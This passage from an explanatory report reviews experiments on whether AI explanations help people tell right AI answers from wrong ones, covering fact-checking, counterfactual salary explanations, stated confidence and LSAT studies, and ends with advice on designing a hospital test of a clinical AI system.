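The difference a − b measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and here it is zero with or without the explanation. To beat accepting everything when p is 80%, people have to reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate they reject right ones. An explanation that led them to accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would meet this condition and give a score of 84.

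The change in accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right on only 40 of the 100 questions, the same rise in acceptance would lower people's score from 46 to 42. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies measure only whether people and AI together do better than people alone. A buyer should also ask for a and b.

### A fact-checking experiment

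In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". Four verdicts were right and four were wrong, and the AI's stated certainty was high for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones. Every participant could open the two documents each verdict was based on.

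One group saw only the verdict and the certainty. Another also read a verdict explanation, which gave the reasons the evidence supported the verdict. A third read an uncertainty explanation, which identified the passages that made the AI more or less certain.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
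| Accepted wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Difference | 37.3 points | 36.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare verdict, but the explanations had no significant effect on what participants accepted. Far fewer participants opened all the evidence when they had an explanation. The explanations may have saved people effort without making their judgement worse, or people may have stopped checking and been lucky that this did little harm.

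*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, gives a longer account with the same main figures. It adds a separate test for over-reliance, which also found no significant difference (p = 0.307). This result offers limited reassurance because each group gave only about 280 answers on wrong verdicts. Even if all these answers were independent, the verdict explanation could plausibly have changed over-reliance by anything from a 4-point decrease to a 12-point increase. The answers also concern just four wrong verdicts, and other claims might give different results.

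The thesis reports that people accepted 50% of verdicts when they said they had used the evidence, and 64% when they said they had not. These figures don't prove that evidence improves judgement, because they combine right and wrong verdicts, and people may have turned to the evidence because they already doubted the AI.

Some secondary results are unreliable. In both accounts, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its verdicts overall (a correlation of 0.425), but the correlation is negative within each of the three groups. The groups' averages for trust and acceptance are too similar for Simpson's paradox to explain this, so at least one sign is probably wrong. According to the thesis, people found explanations less useful when they used the evidence, but the ratings it prints are 5.36 with evidence and 4.73 without.

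No group in the study worked without the AI. Participants could choose only "use AI prediction" or "do more research". Those who rejected the prediction never gave their own answer, so nobody can calculate participants' accuracy. In early trials, the researchers had asked whether each claim was true or false, but people read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. The final design is good for studying how people assess an AI's verdict, but it can't establish whether they needed the AI.

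### Counterfactual explanations and beliefs about causes

A reader can judge the prediction correctly and still learn something false about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested this with a story about Tom, who wants a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant.

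A control group heard nothing about AI. A prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. An explanation group also read a statement about each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone then rated whether they would expect people with an office plant to earn more, a question about association, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of a higher salary, a question about intervention. In the first experiment, with 93 people, the explanations made people more willing than the prediction group to recommend a plant, but did not significantly raise their expectation that people with plants earn more.

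The effect was small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found the same effect. This time, half of each group read a warning that correlation does not imply causation. For the explanation group, the warning added that the explanations described correlations the AI had found, not what causes higher salaries. The warning lowered the explanation group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the prediction group's level.

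This is some evidence that the printed "non-claims" Li recommends can change what readers believe. But participants saw the warning on its own page and again before the questions, so a line of small print might have less effect. The prediction group's recommendations were also higher than the control group's in this experiment, and the warning didn't significantly lower them.

CK is the customer whom the phone operator refused. A letter telling her that another address would have raised her score could mislead her in the same way, so it should carry a similar warning.

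### Length, fluency and stated confidence

People may also respond to features of a text that are unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. In one part of the study, they varied the length of the explanation and whether the model said it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure".

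Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the confidence phrase.

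*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither length nor readability predicted how much a conversational AI persuaded its users. But both changed along with the features the study was testing, so the direct experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence on length. The evidence against fluent writing itself is weaker.

Stated confidence strongly affected people's judgments, which is useful only if the confidence is accurate. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78 for telling right answers from wrong ones, while people reading ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose confidence phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's AUC improved, but their own answers to the questions didn't, probably because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

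*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found a larger benefit from highlighting the figures that a model was unsure about. On a task where the model was unreliable, this raised people's accuracy from 26% to between 53% and 58%. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, participants accepted 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness.

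Stated confidence can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers raised participants' accuracy from 63% to 69% and their average confidence from 67% to 78%. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but confidence rose from 69% to 85%. Explanations can have the same effect when people predict what a model will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised the confidence of 28 participants from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

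### Comparing levels directly

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. "Recovery" here means answering correctly when the AI was wrong.

| Support | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
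| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures are consistent if the AI was right on 60% of the questions, in which case accepting every answer would have scored 60%. Only the group with the language model's explanations did better. That group accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, which the explanation in the 100-question example did not achieve. The group still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

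The comparison covers bare assertion, with and without probabilities, and explanation in natural language, but not correlational support or a causal model, so it can't rank all four levels. The paper recommends different kinds of support for different tasks, so a hospital shouldn't assume the order in the table would hold for pneumonia.

### Whether cheap checking makes the difference

Explanations helped on the LSAT but not in the fact-checking experiment, possibly because explanations help when they make a prediction easy to verify. A logic question contains all the facts the reader needs, so she can check each step of an explanation against the question, but she can't check a sentence about the percentage of water in human skin this way.

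A reader has a reason to check a prediction if:

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose a participant earns a bonus of 10 pence for each right answer, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a check reveals 90% of its errors. The check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 pence, or about seven seconds' pay at £9 an hour. An explanation that points to the exact line in a document can make the check take less time than that. But an explanation can also convince the participant that the AI is unlikely to be wrong, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. Explanations may therefore increase or decrease checking.

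*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 308 people saw answers to difficult factual questions, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding links to sources instead raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68.2%. People also agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, an error that readers can find without checking another source. In one explanation, more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

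*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could not verify the answer. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards both made them accept more answers, whether right or wrong, as the theory predicts. But one format, called dual explanation, did help people tell right answers from wrong ones in the same setting. Making an answer easy to verify therefore can't be the only way an explanation helps.

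Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so many of them may have reacted to the presence of links rather than to what the sources contained. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which a hospital can't take for granted. The explanations in the fact-checking experiment didn't improve people's judgement, even though they referred to specific passages in documents that were one click away, which should have made checking very easy. However, the easy access to documents may already have helped all three groups.

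The theory is probably right that people need something to check an explanation against, but they may not check even when they can. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people given retrieved passages, explanations or both were overconfident when their judgements were wrong. A hospital should therefore record what doctors open as well as what they decide.

### Choosing participants, stakes and time limits

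The participants should be the people who will use the system, such as junior doctors working at night. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who changed the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who know so little about the subject can't show whether an explanation would help a doctor. The study should also ask participants to estimate their own accuracy beforehand. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted, so a group of unusually confident doctors could make a good justification look useless.

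Choosing how many predictions should be wrong is harder. Many experiments make the AI wrong half the time, which may teach participants to be suspicious. Using the AI's real error rate avoids this but needs far more cases. A tester might want 276 answers on wrong predictions per group, as two groups in the fact-checking experiment gave. If each doctor judges 40 cases, she needs 14 doctors per group when half the predictions are wrong, 35 when 20% are wrong and 138 when 5% are wrong. She could run the main study with extra errors, then give a smaller group the real error rate and see whether they accept a larger share of the wrong predictions.

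If doctors will see predictions from two AI systems, the study should show them both predictions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on the wrong answer.

Stakes affect whether checking seems worth the effort. Kim and colleagues and Warren and colleagues both paid everyone a fixed fee, so participants lost no money by answering carelessly. The hospital can make the stakes more realistic without risking patients' lives by using past cases, paying a bonus for correct decisions, and having doctors defend some of their decisions to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

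To set the time limit, the tester should first measure how long doctors spend on a prediction during an ordinary shift. If they take 40 seconds, a study that allows five minutes will probably overestimate how much they check. She can test both limits. If the justification helps only at five minutes, the hospital has to give doctors that time or choose a justification they can check faster.

Once the system is in use, the hospital can check its logs to see how often doctors open the evidence. If 60% opened it in the study but only 10% do on the wards, the hospital can no longer rely on the study's acceptance rates and should repeat the test under current working conditions.
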